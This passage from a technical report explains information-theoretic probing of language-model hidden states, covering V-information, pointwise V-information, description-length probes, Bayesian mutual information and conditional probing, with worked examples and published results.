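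### Predictive families and optional ignorance

A member $f$ of the class takes either a hidden state or a null input, written $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every possible label. Write $f[h](y)$ for the probability of label $y$ given the hidden state, and $f[\varnothing](y)$ for the probability without it. Xu and colleagues call $V$ a predictive family if it meets a condition that they name optional ignorance:

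$$\forall f\in V,\ \forall P\in \mathrm{range}(f),\ \exists f'\in V:\quad f'[h]=P \text{ for every } h,\ \text{ and } f'[\varnothing]=P.$$

In words, if some probe in the class can return a distribution $P$, the class must also contain a probe that always returns $P$, whether or not it is given a hidden state.

A linear probe with a softmax and a bias meets the condition, because with all its weights set to zero, the bias alone can produce $P$. *Conditional probing* (2021), which extends V-information to several inputs, applies the same idea to a network with one hidden layer, where setting the right entries of the first weight matrix to zero makes the network ignore an input. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) points out that most neural networks meet the condition if training can change all their parameters.

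A linear probe without a bias can make the measured information negative, because it cannot ignore the hidden state and always predict the base rate. Suppose that 10 per cent of texts have some property, and that the hidden state is a single number, $+1$ or $-1$, from an unrelated fair coin. Without the hidden state, predicting 10 per cent every time gives a log loss of 0.469 bits. The probe gives the property the probability $1/(1+e^{-wh})$, so if it predicts 10 per cent at $+1$, it must predict 90 per cent at $-1$. Its best choice is $w=0$, which predicts 50 per cent every time and gives a loss of 1 bit. Using the hidden state therefore raises the loss by 0.531 bits, so the measured information is $-0.531$ bits.

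### V-entropy and V-information

The infimum of a set of numbers is the largest number that none of them falls below. Xu and colleagues define two V-entropies, each the infimum of an expected log loss:

$$H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right],\qquad H_V(Y\mid h)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\right].$$

$H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the loss of the no-input baseline. $H_V(Y\mid h)$ is the lowest loss that the class can reach or approach with the hidden state, which the previous section wrote as $L_V$. V-information is the difference:

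$$I_V(h\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid h).$$

Each infimum is taken separately, so the best probe with the hidden state may differ from the best probe without it. If $V$ contains every possible function, the best predictions are the true probabilities, and V-information equals mutual information.

The lowest log loss is minus the highest expected log-likelihood, so the definition can also take the form

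$$I_V(h\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)+\sup_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 f[h](Y)\right].$$

Now replace the supremum with the expected log-likelihood of one fitted probe $\hat f$. The result can only be smaller:

$$H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \hat f[h](Y)\right]\le I_V(h\to Y).$$

Better training or more examples can bring the left-hand side closer to the V-information, but its true value can never exceed it.

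When the baseline's loss equals the entropy $H(Y)$, the two terms combine into one supremum. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, use this form:

$$I_V(h\to Y)=\sup_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{f[h](Y)}{p(Y)}\right].$$

A probe scores one bit on an example when it assigns the true label a probability twice that label's overall frequency.

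The inequality for a fitted probe depends on an accurate baseline. If an experimenter trains the baseline poorly, its loss will be too high, and the baseline's loss minus the probe's loss can exceed the V-information. For a target with few labels, computing the baseline from label frequencies avoids most of this risk. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead train a second model on empty strings, and Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, give the predictor a vector of faint random noise as its null input.

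V-information describes how well the best predictors in a class perform, and the system under study may do much worse. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) compares a system that always classifies a balanced yes-or-no target correctly with one that is wrong half the time. Both have one bit of V-information about the target relative to a common class of predictors. The paper also notes that the subtraction that defines V-information can be undefined. If the class contains only a predictor that always gives the same label a probability of 1, its log loss on a balanced target is infinite both with and without the input.

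### The exclusive-or example

V-information can be zero even when the hidden state completely determines the target. Take the earlier example of two independent coin flips, now written as bits $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let the target be their exclusive or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same. The mutual information is again 1 bit.

A linear logistic probe computes the logit $z=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+b$ and gives the target a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$ of being 1. Write $z_{01}$ for the logit when $h_1=0$ and $h_2=1$, and so on. Then

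$$z_{00}+z_{11}=2b+w_1+w_2=z_{01}+z_{10}.$$

The two logits for equal bits therefore have the same average, $m$, as the two logits for different bits. For a given label, log loss is a convex function of the logit, so replacing two logits with their average cannot increase the loss. Doing this for both pairs gives the probe the logit $m$, and so the same probability, in all four states. The target is 1 in half of the cases, so the best constant probability is 50 per cent, with a loss of 1 bit. The no-input baseline has the same loss, so the V-information is zero.

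A linear threshold can still reach 75 per cent accuracy with the rule "answer 1 if at least one bit is 1". The logistic probe with $w_1=w_2=1$ and $b=-\tfrac12$ makes exactly these decisions, but its average log loss is 1.127 bits, which is worse than guessing. Its loss is 0.68 bits in each of the three states where it is right. When both bits are 1, it gives the correct answer a probability of 18 per cent, for a loss of 2.45 bits.

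The zero is specific to logistic probes, and other linear probes can do better. Suppose the class contains all linear thresholds with two free probabilities, one for each side of the line. A probe can then predict with certainty that the bits are the same when both are 0, and otherwise assign a two-thirds probability to the target being 1. Its loss is $\tfrac34 H_2(\tfrac13)=0.689$ bits, and the V-information for this class is 0.311 bits. The term "linearly decodable" therefore doesn't fully specify a probe class.

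Now give the logistic probe a third input, the product $h_1h_2$. The logit

$$z=c\,(2h_1+2h_2-4h_1h_2-1)$$

is $c$ when the bits differ and $-c$ when they are the same. As in the earlier example of a one-number hidden state, the gain approaches 1 bit as $c$ grows but never reaches it, so the V-information is 1 bit.

### Usable information created by computation

The product is a function of the two bits, so adding it cannot change the mutual information. But adding it raised the V-information from zero to its maximum, so V-information does not satisfy the data-processing inequality.

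Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, an encryption scheme. A message and its encrypted version determine each other for anyone with unlimited computing power, so they have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. If $V$ is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted version has almost no V-information about the topic, while the decrypted version can have plenty because decryption makes the information usable.

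This definition answers the objection from Pimentel and colleagues, who had called the search for syntax in hidden states nonsensical. A hidden state never holds more information about syntax than the text does, but a linear probe can use more of the information when it reads the hidden state. A difference between two layers, or between a trained and an untrained model, then reflects how the network has arranged the information. The drawback is that the result depends on the choice of $V$.

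Xu and colleagues tested V-information on 20-frame synthetic videos of two moving digits. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, however far apart they were. With an image-generating network as the class, V-information was generally higher for frames closer together. An algorithm that used it to order the frames succeeded for frames fewer than nine steps apart. At longer distances the values became irregular, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

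Another of their experiments bears more directly on negative results from probes. Some methods for fair machine learning train a network to produce features from which an adversary cannot predict a sensitive attribute such as gender. In practice this minimises V-information for the adversary's own class. Xu and colleagues attacked such features with networks from several classes, using three datasets from the fairness literature. Attackers from other classes usually extracted more information about the attribute than attackers from the class used in training. A probe's failure to predict an attribute may therefore not mean that other classes of probe would also fail.

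Unlike mutual information, V-information is also asymmetric, so $I_V(h\to Y)$ and $I_V(Y\to h)$ can differ greatly. Modern cryptography relies on functions believed to be easy to compute and hard to invert, such as multiplying two large primes. If $V$ contains everything an efficient algorithm can compute, the primes have much more V-information about their product than the product has about the primes.

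V-information keeps two properties from Shannon's theory. It is never negative, because for every prediction the class can make without the hidden state, optional ignorance guarantees a probe that makes the same prediction with it. It is also zero when the hidden state and the target are independent. In that case, the distribution a probe returns at any particular $h$ is one the class could also have returned without $h$, so the probe cannot beat the baseline at any $h$ and therefore cannot beat it on average. V-information can also be zero when the hidden state and the target are dependent, as in the exclusive or example.

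### Larger classes, and when the lower bound fails

Suppose that a class $U$ contains everything in $V$ and more. An infimum over a larger set can only be lower or equal, so

$$H_U(Y\mid\varnothing)\le H_V(Y\mid\varnothing),\qquad H_U(Y\mid h)\le H_V(Y\mid h).$$

V-information is the difference between the two entropies, and it falls if the baseline improves more than the prediction from the hidden state. A larger class of probes can therefore have less of it. For the same reason V-information can exceed mutual information, which is the value for the largest class of all. Subtracting one definition from the other gives

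$$I_V(h\to Y)-I(h;Y)=\big[H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H(Y)\big]-\big[H_V(Y\mid h)-H(Y\mid h)\big].$$

Both brackets are non-negative. One is the extra loss from restricting the predictor to $V$ when it doesn't see the hidden state, and the other is the extra loss when it does. If the restriction adds more loss without the hidden state, V-information is larger than the mutual information.

V-information can exceed both the target's entropy and the mutual information when the probes are overconfident. The previous section described a probe for a fair bit that is right 80 per cent of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Let $V$ contain every probe that always gives its chosen answer this probability. Optional ignorance holds for this class. Without the hidden state, such a probe is wrong half the time, at a loss of 3.329 bits. With it, the loss is 1.340 bits, so the V-information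 is 1.99 bits. The target has an entropy of only 1 bit, and the mutual information is 0.278 bits if the hidden state is a copy of the bit with one error in five.

Nobody would choose that class on purpose, but regression with squared error leads to the same problem. Suppose the target is a real number and each predictor returns a Gaussian distribution, centred on a linear function of $h$ and with a fixed variance of $\tfrac12$. The density at $y$ is then $\pi^{-1/2}e^{-(y-\mu)^2}$, so the log loss in nats is the squared error plus a constant:

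$$-\ln f[h](y)=(y-\mu(h))^2+\tfrac12\ln\pi.$$

Without the hidden state, the best $\mu$ is the mean of the target, and the expected squared error is its variance. With it, the best $\mu$ is the linear regression of the target on $h$. The constant cancels, and Xu and colleagues obtain

$$I_V(h\to Y)=R^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that the regression explains.

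Let the hidden state be a single Gaussian number with variance 2, and let the target be that number plus independent Gaussian noise, also with variance 2. The target's variance is 4 and $R^2$ is 0.5, so the V-information is 2 nats. The mutual information is

$$I(h;Y)=-\tfrac12\ln(1-R^2)=0.35\text{ nats}.$$

| Loss in nats | Without $h$ | With $h$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with variance fixed at ½ | 4.57 | 2.57 | 2.00 |
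| Gaussian with free variance | 2.11 | 1.77 | 0.35 |

Fitting the variance instead of fixing it enlarges the class and lowers both losses, but the loss without $h$ falls by 2.46 nats and the loss with $h$ by only 0.81. The inflated figure also depends on the units. Halving the target's unit doubles every value and quadruples the variance, which raises the V-information to 8 nats but leaves the mutual information at 0.35.

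For discrete labels, V-information cannot exceed mutual information if the class can return the true label frequencies without using the hidden state, because the baseline's loss is then $H(Y)$ and the first bracket is zero. A softmax with a free bias can return any distribution in which every label has positive probability, and can come arbitrarily close to the others. Dubois and colleagues assume throughout that the class can return the label frequencies in this way, and prove that the baseline then equals the entropy, but they add that the assumption is generally false for regression. They also note that V-information corresponds to the variational lower bound on mutual information, though they regard it as the right quantity to measure and not as an estimate of something else.

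Published statements on this point seem to conflict. Zhu and Rudzicz write that V-information is "neither a lower bound nor an upper bound" for mutual information. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, a method for testing datasets, say that usable information is less than mutual information because real model families are limited. The Gaussian example shows that this is not true in general, though for an ordinary softmax classifier usable information is at most equal to mutual information. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the more careful claim that a task is at least as easy for a larger model family as for a smaller one, provided that both can model the distribution of the labels.

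The first probes in this report were nearly all softmax classifiers with a bias, so the chain

$$H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\hat f[h](Y)\right]\le I_V(h\to Y)\le I(h;Y)$$

applies to them. A probe that predicts a quantity, such as the number of tokens left in a response, needs a separate check.

### Estimating V-information from a finite sample

Nobody has access to the expectations in these definitions. Xu and colleagues define the empirical V-information $\hat I_V$ by replacing both expectations with averages over the same $N$ examples and taking the infima over those averages. The class is then fitted and scored on one sample. They prove that if $\ln f[h](y)$ lies between $-B$ and $B$ for every probe, hidden state and label, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$

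$$\left|I_V(h\to Y)-\hat I_V(h\to Y)\right|\le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(G_V)+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $G_V$ is the set of log-likelihood functions that the probes in $V$ produce, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the set can fit noise. Each example is given a random sign, and the complexity is how well the best-fitting probe's log-likelihoods correlate with those signs, averaged over many draws.

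The proof starts with the largest gap, over all probes in the class, between average loss on the sample and expected loss. Changing one example changes this gap by at most $2B/N$, so by McDiarmid's inequality the gap exceeds its mean by at most $B\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/N}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A standard argument with random signs bounds that mean by $2\mathfrak{R}_N$. Applying the same reasoning to each of the two V-entropies doubles both terms and the probability of failure.

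Take $B=5$, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$. The second term is

$$2\times5\times\sqrt{\frac{2\times4.605}{10{,}000}}=0.30\text{ nats},$$

at a confidence of 98 per cent and before adding anything for complexity. A fair yes-or-no label has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so an uncertainty of 0.30 in either direction is large. Getting this term down to 0.01 nats would take about 9.2 million examples. The guarantee covers every distribution and every probe in the class at once, so the actual error is probably much smaller in most experiments.

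The complexity term typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, but only once there are more examples than the class can memorise. With 769 examples, a linear probe on 768 numbers can usually match any pattern of random signs. If its log-likelihoods range from $-5$ to about 0, $4\mathfrak{R}_N$ is around 10 nats. The theorem still holds, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a label that carries at most 0.69 nats.

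The bound on log-likelihoods also restricts the class. With $B=5$, no probe may assign any label a probability below 0.7 per cent. The logistic probes in the exclusive-or example approach their supremum as their weights grow without limit, so they eventually exceed any fixed $B$. An experimenter who wants the guarantee has to limit the weights or the probabilities, which changes the class and usually lowers its V-information a little.

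In practice, researchers rarely compute $\hat I_V$ as Xu and colleagues define it. They fit a model on training examples and average its log loss on held-out ones, as Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues also call the result empirical V-information and cite the theorem for its accuracy, although they acknowledge that training a neural network may not find the best member of the class. But the theorem applies to the minimum over the whole class on one sample, not to the held-out score of a network that did not reach that minimum.

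Held-out estimates are also very sensitive to overfitting. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes over SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. By the end, the estimated V-information was at its lowest for all four models, but accuracy had barely dropped from its peak, because the models became less certain of correct labels long before they started choosing wrong ones.

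### Pointwise V-information

V-information is an average over examples, and Ethayarajh and colleagues turned it into a score for each one. Let $g$ be the best predictor in the class without the input and $g'$ the best with it, assuming that both exist. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of a hidden state $h$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(h\to y)=-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y)+\log_2 g'[h](y).$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues used texts as inputs and fine-tuned language models as predictors, but the same definition applies to hidden states and probes. The average of PVI over the distribution is the V-information.

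That average is never negative, but individual values can be. In the earlier example of a fair bit and a copy with one error in five, the best predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to the value that the copy shows. When the copy is right, the PVI is $\log_2(0.8/0.5)=0.678$ bits. When it is wrong, the true value gets a probability of 0.2, and the PVI is $\log_2(0.2/0.5)=-1.322$ bits. The average is $0.8\times0.678-0.2\times1.322=0.278$ bits, which is the mutual information. Ignoring the input would give a better prediction when the copy is wrong, but nobody can tell in advance when that will be.

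PVI can be negative for a correct prediction and positive for a wrong one. Suppose that 5 per cent of texts have some property, and that for a text without it the probe gives absence a probability of 80 per cent. The prediction is correct, but the baseline gives absence 95 per cent, so the PVI is −0.25 bits. If a text has the property and the probe gives presence a probability of 40 per cent, the PVI is 3 bits, but the prediction is wrong because the probe gives absence 60 per cent.

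Very low values were useful for finding errors in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a fine-tuned BERT to list the ten lowest-scoring test sentences in CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled for grammaticality. "Cynthia chewed." is labeled "ungrammatical" and scored −3.510 bits, meaning the model gave this label about a ninth to a twelfth of the baseline's probability. They judged the label wrong, since "chew" doesn't need an object. Other sentences on the list, such as "Wash you!" at −4.616 bits, are in fact ungrammatical, and the model was wrong.

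PVI scores are more consistent across models when the dataset contains more usable information. Correlations between models' scores were above 0.80 for SNLI and between 0.40 and 0.65 for CoLA, which contains less usable information.

Researchers also average PVI over part of a dataset, but the result is not the V-information of that part, because $g$ and $g'$ are the best predictors for the whole dataset. The average can be negative. When Ethayarajh and colleagues showed BERT only the first sentence of each SNLI pair, the mean PVI was 0.032 bits for pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and −0.016 bits for each of the other two labels. The V-information computed on pairs with only one of these labels would be exactly zero, because the label is constant.

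Researchers have since used the measure outside probing. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) applied it to product listings on Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini decide which products to select, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict those decisions with and without the text of the listing, separately for listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Mean PVI was 0.143 bits higher in the later period, over 40 per cent of the largest possible rise. They found similar results with other prompts and models. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to find the best predictor in so large a family, so each period's figure reflects the models they fitted rather than the supremum itself.

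## Accounting for probe capacity, data and the input text, 2020 to 2026

V-information depends on the class of probes, which the experimenter chooses. It does not reflect how many examples a probe needs to predict well, and it includes information that a much simpler predictor could have extracted from the input text. Several measures proposed since 2020 are designed to account for probe capacity, data or the input text.

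### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov replaced a probe's accuracy with the length of a message. Alice has a set of hidden states with their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they have agreed on a probe $q$ in advance, she needs

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(y_i\mid h_i)$$

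bits, give or take one. This is the probe's log loss added up over the dataset. But Bob doesn't have the probe that Alice trained, so the message must also convey the probe. The total is the description length of the labels given the hidden states.

One way to pay for the probe is to send its weights. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training looks for the distribution $\beta$ over the weights $\theta$ that minimises

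$$L_{\mathrm{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)\right].$$

The divergence is the description length of the probe's weights. It is low for weights that need little precision, and Voita and Titov's training method also removes units the probe doesn't need.

The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with a uniform code, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at examples $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, and $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples,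 the length is

$$L_{\mathrm{online}} = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 q_i(y_j\mid h_j).$$

Suppose 800 examples are labeled yes or no, with both labels equally likely, and the blocks end at examples 100, 200, 400 and 800. The table compares two hypothetical layers of a model.

| Examples sent | Probe trained on | Layer A, loss per label | Layer A, bits | Layer B, loss per label | Layer B, bits |
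|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Total | | | 290 | | 390 |

By the last block the two probes do equally well, so the final loss alone doesn't distinguish the layers. The message for layer B is 100 bits longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that loss. Voita and Titov subtract the total loss of a probe trained on all the data from the message length and attribute the remaining bits to the probe. If that loss is 0.2 bits per label for both layers, the labels account for 160 bits of each message, and the probe accounts for 130 bits for layer A and 230 for layer B.

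The saving still gives a lower bound on mutual information, because on average no code can save more than the mutual information. Without the hidden states, Alice would need 800 bits, so for layer A she saves 510, or 0.64 bits per label. A final probe with a held-out loss of 0.2 bits per label would give a bound of 0.8 bits per label. Description length gives the weaker bound because it includes the bits needed to learn the probe.

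Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary part-of-speech tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and took ELMo's hidden states as input. ELMo's layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They split the data into eleven blocks, the first of which held 0.1 per cent of it.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Online code, real tags (kbit) | Online code, control (kbit) |
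|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but encoding the arbitrary tags took a message 1.75 times as long. At layer 1 the real tags took 0.10 bits per word and the arbitrary ones 0.56, compared with 5.49 for a uniform code over 45 tags. The variational code gave similar lengths. Training with it at layer 1 kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the arbitrary tags.

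The method also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices, part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 fell by only 2.1 points, from 97.8 to 95.7, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kbit. Zhang and Bowman saw a large difference of this kind only after cutting the training set, and Hewitt and Liang only after shrinking the probe. The online code is shorter when a probe learns quickly from the hidden states, and the variational code is shorter when a small probe is enough. The two codes agree closely, which suggests that both depend on how regular the relation between states and labels is.

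Description length was also less sensitive to arbitrary choices. At layer 0, the real task ranked ahead of the control by description length in all ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried, but by accuracy in only two. Changing the random seed could change which of the two upper layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter description length.

The main weakness of description length is that it depends on the size of the dataset. If the imaginary experiment continued to 8,000 examples, with both probes keeping a loss of 0.2 bits, the totals would be 1,730 and 1,830 bits. Layer B's message would be only 6 per cent longer, compared with 34 per cent at 800 examples, although neither layer has changed. As data increases, the total grows without limit, but the length per label approaches the final loss because the extra bits sent while the probe was learning are spread over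 more labels. Two description lengths are therefore comparable only if they come from the same labels and the same blocks. The experimenter also still has to choose a class of probes.

### Bayesian mutual information

The growth of description length with the data was one reason for a different measure from Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They ask how much information an agent can get from the hidden state after seeing a given number of examples. The agent starts with a prior distribution over the weights of a probe, updates it on a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples, and predicts by averaging over the weights that it still considers possible:

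$$q(y\mid h,d_N)=\int q(y\mid h,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid d_N)\,d\theta.$$

It forms a second prediction, $q(y\mid d_N)$, without the hidden state. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between the two log losses,

$$I_\theta(h\to Y\mid d_N)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y\mid d_N)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y\mid h,d_N)\right],$$

where the averages use the true distribution of states and labels, so the agent pays for its mistaken beliefs. If Alice sent one label at a time, the second loss would be her expected cost for label $N+1$. Description length adds up the whole learning curve, while Bayesian mutual information compares one point on it with a baseline.

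The value can be negative. Suppose $h$ and $Y$ are independent fair coins, but the agent's prior gives them a two-thirds probability of matching. Without $h$, the agent predicts 50 per cent and loses 1 bit. With $h$, it loses 0.585 bits when the coins match and 1.585 when they do not, or 1.085 on average, so the value of seeing the hidden state is −0.085 bits.

Bayesian mutual information can also violate the data-processing inequality, under which no function of the hidden state can hold more information than the hidden state itself. Pimentel and Cotterell prove this with a count $c$ that follows a Poisson distribution with mean $m$, and a yes-or-no target that is yes with probability $1/(1+e^{-(c-m)})$. The agent knows this formula but not $m$. Suppose the mean is 10, the count is 12, and the agent considers means of 10 and 14 equally likely. The probability of yes would be 88 per cent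 with a mean of 10 and 12 per cent with a mean of 14, so the agent predicts 50 per cent and has an expected loss of 1 bit. If the agent is instead given only $c-m$, which is 2, it can correctly predict 88 per cent without knowing $m$, and its expected loss is 0.53 bits.

Subtracting a constant is reversible, so the count and the centred count contain the same Shannon information about the target. The inequality holds for a predictor that already knows the true probability of the target given any input. An agent with limited data does not know this probability, and centring the count requires knowing the mean. Similarly, a language model can process a text in ways that a probe would otherwise have to learn from labelled examples.

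V-information also violates the inequality, but it does so because the probes can compute only a limited set of functions, and more data does not remove this limit. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under standard conditions, their measure approaches mutual information as $N$ grows if the agent's possible beliefs include the true distribution, and approaches V-information otherwise. At any $N$, their measure is at most the mutual information if the agent's prediction without the hidden state is at least as close to the truth as the average of its predictions with it.

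Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to predict parts of speech and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using from one example to a whole corpus. The baseline was a smoothed count of how often each label had occurred. Probes on random vectors, fixed for each word, at first did much worse than probes on fastText vectors, but the gap slowly closed with more data, most clearly in English. The theory predicts this, since both kinds of vector identify the word. For English dependency labels with little data, BERT and two related models gave negative values while fastText gave positive ones. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting on high-dimensional states.

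The experiments only approximate the definition, because the integral over a neural network's weights has no closed form. Pimentel and Cotterell instead used the single most probable setting of the weights. This makes the agent an ordinary probe with a penalty on large weights, and the result a learning curve measured against a baseline. The approximation may explain some of the negative values, because averaging over many settings usually gives less extreme probabilities than using one. The measure also depends on the prior at every finite $N$, much as V-information depends on the class.

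### Probes that copy a component of the model

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that a probe meant to measure how much information a component could extract from its input should have exactly that component's architecture. The class $V$ then contains every function the component could compute with some setting of its weights. A linear probe with a softmax fits this principle at the last layer, because the model's output step has that form. Hidden states in the middle of the network feed into attention heads and nonlinear layers, so the principle gives no reason to prefer linear probes there.

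They applied it to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. A head compares word $i$ with word $j$ through two matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1 over all $j$:

$$a_{ij}=(Kh_i)^\top Qh_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'}e^{a_{ij'}}}.$$

The target was the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probe has the form of a head with newly trained $K$ and $Q$, and gives a tree $T$ the probability

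$$q(T\mid h)=\frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in T}w_{ij}}{\sum_{T'}\prod_{(i,j)\in T'}w_{ij}}.$$

The sum covers every possible tree for the sentence. There are far too many trees to list, but the matrix–tree theorem makes it possible to compute the sum without listing them.

For English sentences, a deep network estimated the total information about the tree at 31.2 bits. The attention probe recovered 28.0 bits (90 per cent) from BERT at its best layer, 27.7 (89 per cent) from the related model ALBERT and 25.5 (82 per cent) from RoBERTa. The 3.2 bits it did not recover from BERT are about the uncertainty of a choice among nine equally likely trees. Forcing $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, as in some earlier probes for syntax, reduced the best result to 23 bits. The probe did not recover most of the tree from an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture, so the result depends partly on training.

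The percentages depend on the estimate of 31.2 bits, and a better deep network would raise that estimate and lower the percentages. More fundamentally, the measure captures what a head could extract, which may differ from what it does extract. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights of BERT's actual heads into the formula for the tree, no single head produced anything close to the syntactic tree. Several heads may each compute part of the tree, or the model may not use it at all. The measure also applies to only one head at a time, and several heads followed by a nonlinear layer can compute things that a single head cannot.

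### Conditional V-information

A probe on a hidden state may succeed only because the state still identifies the word. The usual remedy was to subtract the score of a probe on a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, but this can go wrong even with perfect probes. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, gives the example of a sentence that uses "record" as both a noun and a verb. A probe on word vectors gives both uses the same tag and gets 75 per cent of the words right. If a hidden state encodes the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, and is zero otherwise, a probe on it gets 25 per cent right. Subtraction then gives −50 points, although the state holds exactly the information that the word vectors lack. A probe given both the word vectors and the hidden state gets every word right, a gain of 25 points over the baseline.

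*Conditional probing*, the paper by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues behind this example, turns the comparison into a form of V-information:

$$I_V(h\to Y\mid B)=H_V(Y\mid B)-H_V(Y\mid B,h).$$

To estimate how much the hidden state adds to what a probe can decode from the baseline, the experimenter trains one probe on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros and another on the baseline joined to the hidden state, then subtracts the second probe's held-out log loss from the first's. The zeros keep the two inputs the same length without adding information.

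The true value is never negative if the class meets a stronger form of optional ignorance, in which probes can ignore any part of the input. The second probe can then always match the first by giving the hidden state zero weight. For the same reason, it can match a probe that sees only the hidden state. Simple subtraction estimates $H_V(Y\mid B)-H_V(Y\mid h)$, so the conditional value exceeds it by

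$$H_V(Y\mid h)-H_V(Y\mid B,h)\ge 0,$$

which is what the baseline adds to the hidden state. A layer that has lost some information about the word therefore scores lower under subtraction, even if it has kept everything that it learned from context.

Hewitt and colleagues used the new method to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second because the word is easier to identify from the first. The results below are in bits and come from linear probes, with layer 0 as the baseline.

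| Target | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

At least half of the gap between the layers disappears for parts of speech, as Hewitt and Liang's explanation predicts, but the gap for dependency labels only narrows from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. The effect was easier to see in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its word vectors. Subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the lost information is mostly what the word vectors already had, and that the rest persists much deeper into the network.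 Both methods showed the same trend for named entities and sentiment.

The sentiment row indicates the error in these estimates. At layer 1 the conditional value is 0.01 bits below the value from subtraction, which is impossible for the true quantities. Rounding could explain this, but 0.01 bits is also the whole remaining gap between the layers for fine-grained parts of speech. The method subtracts one fitted probe's result from another's, so it can also show a gain where none exists.

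Even when known exactly, conditional V-information measures what the hidden state adds beyond what the probe class can extract from the baseline, which may be less than all the information the baseline contains. Suppose the baseline $B$ consists of two independent fair bits, the target is their exclusive or, and the hidden state is a single number that already holds the answer. For logistic probes, the conditional V-information is a full bit, but the conditional mutual information is zero because the two bits determine the answer. The layer has computed the answer from the baseline without adding information from elsewhere. Experimenters often want to detect such computation, but it doesn't show that the hidden state has picked up anything from the context.

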